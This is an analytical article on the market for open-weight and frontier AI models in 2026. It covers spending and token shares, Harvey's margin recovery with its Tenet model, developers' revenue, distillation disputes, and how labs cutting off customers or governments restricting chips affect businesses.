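Much of this traffic goes to models that few companies could run themselves. In Menlo's 2026 survey, 61% of American businesses' spending on open models went to Kimi models, including Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models available. Another 11% went to Zhipu's GLM models, the latest of which have hundreds of billions of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many of the small models that companies tune, received 3%.

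Tully and colleagues found that in 2025 businesses used Meta's Llama more than any other open model, while Chinese models made up about a tenth of their open-model use. By September 2026, Chinese models accounted for 89% of open-model spending and Llama for 7%.

Vercel, Menlo and Databricks group models by maker, not by parameter count, so their figures can't be used to calculate small models' share. Vercel's open-weight total also leaves out most small models, because it counts only four labs that serve their own models on the gateway (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu). It omits Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Databricks names Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot in its charts and groups all other open-weight makers under "Other".

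DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed more tokens in July than any other model on Vercel's gateway, at a sixteenth of the average price. A low price doesn't show that a model is small, since it can also come from efficient design or a thin margin. Closed labs compete for the same low-priced work. GPT-5-Nano, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5 model, accounted for 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added on the gateway that month.

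Small specialised models are especially easy to miss because they often run where nobody outside the company counts tokens. When Intercom replaced GPT-4.1 with its own summariser, for example, the work continued but no longer counted as API use. Menlo's 2025 spending total excluded both chips and payments to model hosts, so it would not have included what Intercom pays instead. A company that runs a 4-billion-parameter model on a graphics card in its own office doesn't appear in any of these sources.

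### Do uses move to small models as they mature?

Zhang has an explanation for why his company runs mostly on open models while businesses in general do not. A company starting to use AI for something new doesn't yet know what inputs will arrive or how the system will fail, so it pays for the most capable general model. Once it knows, it no longer needs most of that general ability, and a small model tuned for the job is good enough and faster. Customer support reached this stage early. Meanwhile, businesses started thousands of new projects on frontier models, so the open share fell even though no mature use had moved back to frontier models.

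Zhang expects projects that now use frontier models to move to open models eventually, but not soon, because few of them are settled enough to justify the training. He predicts that the open share of spending will not start to rise for "many years". In Menlo's surveys, that share has so far fallen from 6% to 4%, which is consistent with his prediction.

The rise in token share fits his account less well. On Vercel's gateway, the open-weight share went from 36% to 56% in one month, and a company's products do not mature that quickly. Better models are a more likely cause. GLM-5.2's daily volume grew about fiftyfold in the two weeks after its release in June. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, so companies that found open models too weak in the winter may have found them good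 enough by summer. Tully and colleagues similarly attributed the earlier fall to the lack of a major Llama release since April 2025.

Tuning has also spread much more slowly than open models. In Menlo's surveys, the share of AI developers who used post-training rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Most of the new open-weight traffic therefore probably goes to general models that users have not tuned, which is a change of supplier rather than the specialisation Zhang describes.

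Coding does not fit his argument well. It was the first use of generative AI to become a large business, and it is the largest use on Vercel's gateway, so by his reasoning it should have moved a long way towards small tuned models. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens in July, but Anthropic collected more than 80% of what customers spent on coding agents. Vercel thinks companies choose models by how difficult the task is and how serious a mistake would be. If so, a company would use different models for a support reply and a large software change, however long it had been doing both.

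Teams on the gateway also move in both directions. In July about a quarter of them cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter, typically teams that had been paying less than average, paid at least 20% more. Few customers seem to have settled on a model. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports from Vercel's data that a model now has a half-life of about six weeks. Zhang could answer that most uses are still immature, and that a company with a tuned model would probably run it somewhere else.

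Data on individual applications could decide this. A gateway or large company would need to record when each application started, which model it used each month, how large that model was and whether anyone had tuned it. Zhang would be right if older applications moved to small tuned models more often than new ones started on them, including in months when no strong open model had just come out. If older applications kept upgrading to the latest general model, or moved to a cheap closed one such as Luna, he would be wrong about most of the market even if he is right about support.

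### Who runs models on their own machines, and why

Counts of companies using open-weight models mostly capture those that pay another company to host them. In July, Vercel estimated from June data that about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and can see what its customers pay for, found that 6.1% of businesses buying AI paid a model-serving platform such as Together AI in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). These platforms host models for other companies, so the figure is weak evidence about self-hosting.

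The closest evidence on companies that manage their own chips comes from a VentureBeat survey, in which 81% of the organisations running AI in production said the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. Some of those chips are probably rented and some do other work, but for a company serving a language model on its own hardware, each token costs at least twice as much when the hardware is idle at least half the time as it would at full use.

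Fortune lists three reasons for choosing open-weight models: lower cost, the ability to tune them, and more control, including more assurance that a supplier won't train a competing product on the company's data. Falconer puts control first. He adds that a company holding the weights can keep using the model if its supplier closes, changes its terms or gets a new owner. This is his opinion, not a survey result. Zhang says customers' comfort with self-hosted models was only a side benefit for Decagon.

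Large companies also give data security as a reason to choose closed models. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies. According to The Decoder, more than a third preferred closed models, and the preference was growing. Their technology chiefs said that closed models improved faster, that their companies had too few AI specialists, and that they were concerned about data security.

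This makes sense for a company that trusts the lab's security team more than its own. The survey predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so some of these companies may since have changed their minds about how fast open models improve, but better open models would not have given them more security staff.

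## What developers earn, and how the frontier labs respond

Developers of open-weight models have to earn money from something other than the weights. Only a few have disclosed how much they earn this way, and the labs that sell frontier models earn far more.

### What open and specialised developers sell

Mistral has built a business around open-weight models. It sells hosted versions of its models and tools for building custom ones (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). Its Forge service helps a company generate artificial training data and train a model on it, and its Studio service turns that model into an agent that can search the company's records. Mistral also sells Vibe, a ready-made agent that writes code and prepares spreadsheets. Customers can run Vibe on their own premises, which helps in industries with strict data rules.

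Mistral says it has more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus and HSBC. In February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said its revenue run rate was more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. A run rate is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so Mistral had sold about $33 million in a month. Its actual revenue for 2025 was about $200 million, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral AI Reportedly Valued at $14B After $200M in 2025 Revenue*, which relies on a Forbes profile. If all the February sales came from the 100 or so large customers it had then, each was paying about $4 million a year on average. Mistral seems to depend more on a small number of big contracts than on selling cheap tokens.

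Mistral's reported revenue targets for 2026 are hard to compare. In April it forecast monthly sales of $80 million by December, an annual rate of $960 million. This is close to the $1 billion run rate that The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* reports as its goal. VentureBeat reported a target of €1 billion ($1.17 billion) in revenue "for 2026", but monthly sales rising steadily from $33 million to $80 million would total only about $680 million over the year. Either Mistral raised its target or the €1 billion is also a run rate.

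None of these figures separates private deployments from ordinary API use, so they can't show how much Mistral earns because its weights are open. Its plans suggest it expects to earn more by owning the machines its models run on. It is investing $1.4 billion in data centres in Sweden, and Mensch argues that an AI supplier to large companies has to own everything from the chips to the finished product. Owning the data centres would also help Mistral compete with rival hosts, since customers who want its model on its own European servers can only buy that from Mistral.

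Cohere sells a similar service without giving away as much. It has published the weights of models such as Command A for non-commercial use only, so a company that wants to run one in its business needs a contract. Cohere will install the model in the customer's cloud account or data centre and adapt it to the customer's documents.

IBM releases its Granite models under a permissive licence and charges for the products and services that large, cautious organisations want with them. It sells software for running and monitoring models, sells consulting to fit them into older systems, and protects customers who use Granite through its platform against copyright claims. A hospital could download Granite for free, but it would then bear that legal risk itself. IBM doesn't report Granite's revenue.

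Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets it ask for payment from the hosts that are big enough to undercut it. According to The Next Web, anyone may build on the model, but a company that sells access to it and has more than $20 million of revenue in any twelve months needs a separate agreement.

Nvidia has the least need to charge for a model, because it sells chips to nearly everyone else in this business. In September 2026 it bought Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models, for $12.9 billion. The analyst Zeus Kerravala, quoted by Gillin, wrote that most large companies find, adapt and deploy open-weight models through Hugging Face. Nvidia now owns the site where many of its future chip customers choose a model. It also invests in Mistral, and its chief executive led an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models.

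A month earlier the payments company Stripe had bought OpenRouter, reportedly for $7.5 billion. OpenRouter and Hugging Face both distribute other developers' models, so some of the largest sums paid in the open-weight business have gone to distributors.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish small open models alongside the closed systems they charge for. Google and Microsoft also rent out the machines that customers use to run open models, including other companies' models, so they can earn money whether customers choose open or closed models. OpenAI has less to gain from a customer who runs gpt-oss on another company's chips. Salesforce makes its money from software for managing customer records. It can give away a voice model and charge for Fin, which had almost $100 million in annual revenue in the spring, because both make that software more useful.

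Other companies train models but don't sell them separately. Forrester lists Thomson Reuters, which trained a model on its legal and tax material; the insurer Travelers, which built one to help its underwriters; and Optimizely, which has several for marketing. Their return comes from existing products or lower costs, so it won't appear in counts of AI revenue.

### How much more the frontier labs earn

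Anthropic and OpenAI sell far more than any specialist that has disclosed its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took Anthropic's quarterly figure from its updated filing for a stock market listing. The two labs' run rates come from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which warns that the labs may not measure revenue the same way. Harvey's figure comes from its co-founder, as reported in Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026).

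| Company | Reported revenue | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Over $400 million | Run rate, February 2026 |
| Harvey | Over $400 million | Annual recurring revenue, September 2026 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | Run rate, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | Run rate, end of July 2026 |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | Actual revenue, July to September 2026 |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged more than $400 million every two and a half days. It rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, an increase thirteen times Mistral's annualised revenue as of February.

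Investors nevertheless pay more for each dollar of a specialist's sales. They valued Harvey at about 39 times its annual recurring revenue. PitchBook (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, about 15 times its July run rate. Investors in Harvey must therefore expect much faster growth, or much better profit margins than it has had this year.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Open-weight models gained a large share of tokens on Vercel's gateway over the same summer, which raises the question of whether they caused the slowdown. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, leaves the cause open but suggests that demand for products such as Claude Code may be close to saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes most of the slowdown to competition among frontier labs. He says that customers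 disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and that Fable had problems over data retention. He also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer.

The filing attributes about $600 million of lost revenue between the two quarters to contract discounts and to lower prices on new model versions. Without that loss, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown in growth. The cuts could also be a response to OpenAI as much as to open-weight models.

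Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, largely unrelated to the $600 million. It blames the loss mainly on expensive computing bought on short contracts, and it also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

### Harvey's margin

Harvey is the best-known company to have trained its own model after the fees for rented ones grew too high. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to about minus 50% by June. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for Harvey includes model fees. For every $100 of revenue, that cost rose from about $50 to about $150.

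Harvey updated its AI agents in March, and customers began using them much more. It says its token use has risen twentyfold this year. An agent that reads a whole case file uses far more tokens than a lawyer asking a question, and Harvey had to pay for them all. OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun to charge business customers for usage on top of their subscriptions. If Harvey's revenue in June was close to the $350 million annual rate that The Next Web reported in August, it was losing around $15 million a month before it paid for offices, sales staff or research.

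Harvey released Tenet in August. By 21 September, when Bloomberg reported the story, the company's margin was positive again. Bloomberg's unnamed sources credited the launch and "other changes" in how Harvey uses AI. Harvey declined to comment on its finances.

For the margin to turn positive, Harvey's costs had to fall by more than a third relative to its revenue. If it switched to models that cost a tenth as much, it would need to move the work behind about 37% of its spending, and it had at most seven weeks after the launch to do so. But Harvey announced Tenet as a research preview and wrote that it still had to expand its computing capacity to bring this work "from research to production". A model at that stage is unlikely to have taken over that much work so quickly.

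Tenet's cost also probably depends more on its base model, Kimi K3, than on its training. Harvey rewarded attempts that used fewer tokens, and the training produced a better model that costs about the same as K3. Most of the saving against a closed model would therefore come from K3's low price, which Harvey could have had without any training. The training made K3 good enough to use on more legal work. On Harvey's public test of long legal tasks, Tenet fully completed roughly one task in five, compared with one in ten for K3, a gain of nine percentage points.

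The case for large savings is stronger for some of Harvey's other models. Harvey trained a version of the open-weight GLM-5.2 to extract information from up to 10,000 documents at a time, and says it gives better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. Replacing a frontier model makes sense here because the work is narrow and repetitive, and its cost grows with every document. Harvey also says its small 27-billion-parameter search model cut the cost of each query by 90%. It said it would add both capabilities to its product over time, so they too may have contributed little by September.

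The "other changes" could include sending simple requests to cheaper models, shortening prompts, reusing cached text or charging customers more for heavy use. Harvey was already choosing between several suppliers' models for each task. Since it is unclear which of these changes Harvey made, the recovery is weak evidence that training a model helps, and stronger evidence that controlling how many requests go to the most expensive model does.

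The training was cheap for a company of this size. Peng and colleagues used a price of $4 an hour for each of Nvidia's older B200 chips. At that rate, 150 chips for two months would cost about $860,000. Harvey's newer B300s probably cost more, and Harvey also paid lawyers and outside firms to write and check the practice tasks. Even at several times that figure, the project would have cost less than the company lost in June.

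### Who does the hardest work

Anthropic also discussed the trend with investors. At a forum in its offices, it showed them a slide on startups that build their own models and told them that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had an obvious reason to make this point, but Harvey's own results support it. Tenet came second on Harvey's test of long legal tasks. Harvey also expects to keep using frontier models. Gabe Pereyra, one of its founders, said that its agents would learn to "ask for help from frontier models or human partners", much as a senior associate does, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026).

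A frontier lab can keep a customer's hardest work and still lose most of that customer's spending. AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% when it moved work to open models, and measured a 2% fall in quality, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Its programmers still use frontier models to write code, but a cheaper model can summarise finished code. Pinterest now pays $8 for work that used to cost $100 on a closed model. Both are large companies with engineers who can choose a model for each job and check the results. A company without such engineers is less likely to find out which of its requests a cheaper model could handle.

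Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and Williams calculates that its annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitment. If it lost the routine work and served only the hardest requests, it would probably not earn enough.

### Price cuts and usage charges

The labs' most direct response is to sell cheap models themselves, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Luna. This helps OpenAI remain the supplier when a customer no longer needs its best model, and the customer doesn't have to learn how to run a model.

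A lab can't apply the same cut to everything it sells. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, which means the company spent about $56 to serve every $100 of sales. If Anthropic cut all its prices by 14% and its costs and sales volume stayed the same, the margin would fall to 35%. PitchBook estimates that the company would be worth 70% to 81% less than its $965 billion valuation if the margin fell below 35%. Lower prices can increase usage, and the cost of serving each token usually falls over time, so a lab can afford some cuts. But it makes sense to offer the biggest cuts on small models, where buyers have the most alternatives.

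Heavy users of the best models have seen the opposite. The usage charges that hurt Harvey make a lab's income grow with each customer's token count, and agents have pushed those counts up quickly. The charges protect the lab from Harvey's problem, where the customer's fee stays the same while the cost of serving them grows. They also give the largest customers the strongest reason to move their easy work elsewhere.

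### Limits on learning from a rival's model

The labs' terms of service generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. This is a problem for companies that follow the procedure of Belcak and colleagues and train a small model on a frontier model's logged answers. A furniture shop that trains its own ticket sorter is hardly competing with OpenAI, but a company that sells a support agent might be. Harvey chose an open model, Kimi 2.6, to mark Tenet's practice work because of its quality and efficiency, but the choice also meant that no closed lab's model did the marking.

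The labs worry most about large-scale copying. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". He wrote that distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch and can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. He added that many of the companies doing it release open-weight models.

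Amodei also denied that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models, and said that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop criminals and would only protect American AI companies from competition. He wanted limits on selling advanced chips to China, and safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He gives national security as his reason, but if chip limits and a crackdown on distillation worked, they would also weaken the labs whose models Harvey and many of Anthropic's other customers use as alternatives to Claude.

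Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI publish open models, so restrictions on such models could have hurt them. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

### Cut-off customers and Mensch's warning

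A lab can also refuse to sell access to its models. In 2025 Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to Claude, which the coding tool relied on, when reports suggested that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic was already selling its own coding agent, Claude Code. In September 2026 OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought its maker. SpaceX also owns Elon Musk's AI business, which competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI said Musk's companies had previously broken its terms of service.

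Mensch spent July warning customers that closed models give their providers immense leverage, citing Windsurf as an example. A lab can cut off a company that builds its product on a closed model, or charge it more, at any time. The lab may also sell a competing product, and it can see from its sales to the customer how well the customer's idea is working. With open weights, the customer can keep running the model it has or move it to another host.

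Harvey's experience supports part of his case. When its costs rose, it depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, any of which could build a competing legal product. OpenAI was also an investor in Harvey. The European Union's Data Act gives customers the right to leave a supplier, but it does little for those whose supplier stops serving them.

Governments can also interrupt access to models. In *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, developers told Palazzolo that they had built products on Anthropic's Fable 5, which was withdrawn soon after its release. Anthropic now sells a later version. The episode revived European calls for home-grown AI, according to Law Gazette's *US government's clashes with AI pioneers over national security*. American restrictions also gave companies a reason to try Chinese models. Mistral benefits from worry about losing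 access to American models, so Mensch has a commercial interest in spreading it.

The usual reply is that customers can limit a lab's leverage by buying from several labs. Harvey did this for years, and law firms have a special reason to insist on it. In an interview described in Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning*, Pereyra gave the example of a firm that uses only Anthropic's models and wants to represent OpenAI, which would not want its documents to go to a competitor. A provider with as much leverage as Mensch describes also wouldn't need to give up $600 million in a quarter to price cuts and discounts. The cut-offs that Mensch and others cite involved coding tools that a rival lab had just bought or was about to buy. An insurer or furniture shop is much less likely to be in that position.

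Many buyers also prefer to accept the risk. *Why Businesses Are Skipping Open-Source Models*, Victor's look back at 2024, found that businesses would pay extra for AI that needed little setup. OpenAI and Anthropic each increased revenue by at least 500% that year, although Meta and Mistral were offering free models. Open models have improved much since then, but running one still takes staff many companies don't have.

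Harvey bought from three labs, but its costs still tripled relative to its revenue and its margin collapsed. Buying from several labs protects a customer when one lab cuts it off or raises its price alone. It works less well when every good model is expensive for the work in question. In that case, an open-weight model that several hosts sell at close to cost limits what all the labs can charge. A company can benefit from that limit without using open models, since it can threaten to switch to one.

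### How long an advantage lasts

In 2025, Harvey's own tests showed that several newer general models beat its original system on particular legal tasks, according to Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at drafting, and OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were better at complex trial preparation. Harvey decided to tune several suppliers' models instead of building its own. A year later it was training a model again, starting from a much stronger open base model.

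Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag frontier models by about 4.4 months, which fits Amodei's remark that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Mozilla measured how long a task the models can handle, so the lag matters less for a model that sorts tickets than for an agent that handles an unfamiliar lawsuit.

If a company spends two months training a specialised model on a base that is four months behind the frontier, as Harvey did, the model's general ability is about six months behind at release. The extra training has to improve the model by more than six months of progress at the frontier labs would, and by more each month until the company trains again on a newer base. The gain has been large enough on short tasks with plenty of examples, but often not on long tasks, where general models are also improving quickly.

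Harvey can reuse its practice tasks and marking schemes to train each new base model, and at roughly a million dollars in chips per run, it could afford to do this several times a year. The tasks should therefore keep their value for longer than any one version of Tenet, though that value is safer if competitors can't get them. Harvey published its legal benchmark for anyone to use, and Pereyra accepted the risk that a lab's models might perform best on it. Intercom's records of support conversations are better protected because they are private.

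This plan also depends on others continuing to release good base models for free. Most of the best ones come from China, though there are American ones too. Abridge, for example, is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights, according to Constantin.

Washington could interrupt the supply of open-weight models from China by banning their use or by tightening its limits on chips. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned reports that some American officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban could cover models that companies already run, such as Tenet. Amodei also wrote that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than America's without American chips, and he wants a crackdown on smuggling and workarounds to the existing limits.

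Tighter chip limits could slow Chinese labs' releases, which would hurt specialists even if each new base model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. A base that starts four months behind the frontier would be ten months behind when a successor arrived six months later, or sixteen if the successor took a year. Other Chinese labs' releases could narrow the gap somewhat, but the same limits would affect those labs.

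Chip limits would not affect Kimi K3, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public. Unless a ban stops it, a company that has downloaded its base model therefore has more time to find a replacement than Windsurf had. The Next Web points out that under the EU's AI Act, a company that adapts another developer's general model takes on the main legal duties for it only if the change is substantial, with a guideline threshold of about a third of the original training computation. Tenet almost certainly falls below that threshold, so a European law firm that uses it would have to rely on Moonshot, in Beijing, for much of the documentation about the underlying model.

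A developer's risk of losing customers to the frontier labs depends on why those customers chose it. Customers who want a cheap way to sort tickets can switch to Luna or its successor as soon as it does the job well enough, and switching may take an afternoon. Harvey's customers are harder to win away, but Harvey has to keep retraining to stay close to general models that improve at the same tasks. Mistral's customers in government, defence or banking may have chosen it because they want to run the model on their own machines and have a European supplier to call when it fails. Being a few months behind the frontier would matter less to them, and a cheaper American API wouldn't meet those requirements. Google's sealed version of Gemini for customers' own data centres competes for some of this work, but it still comes from an American company.
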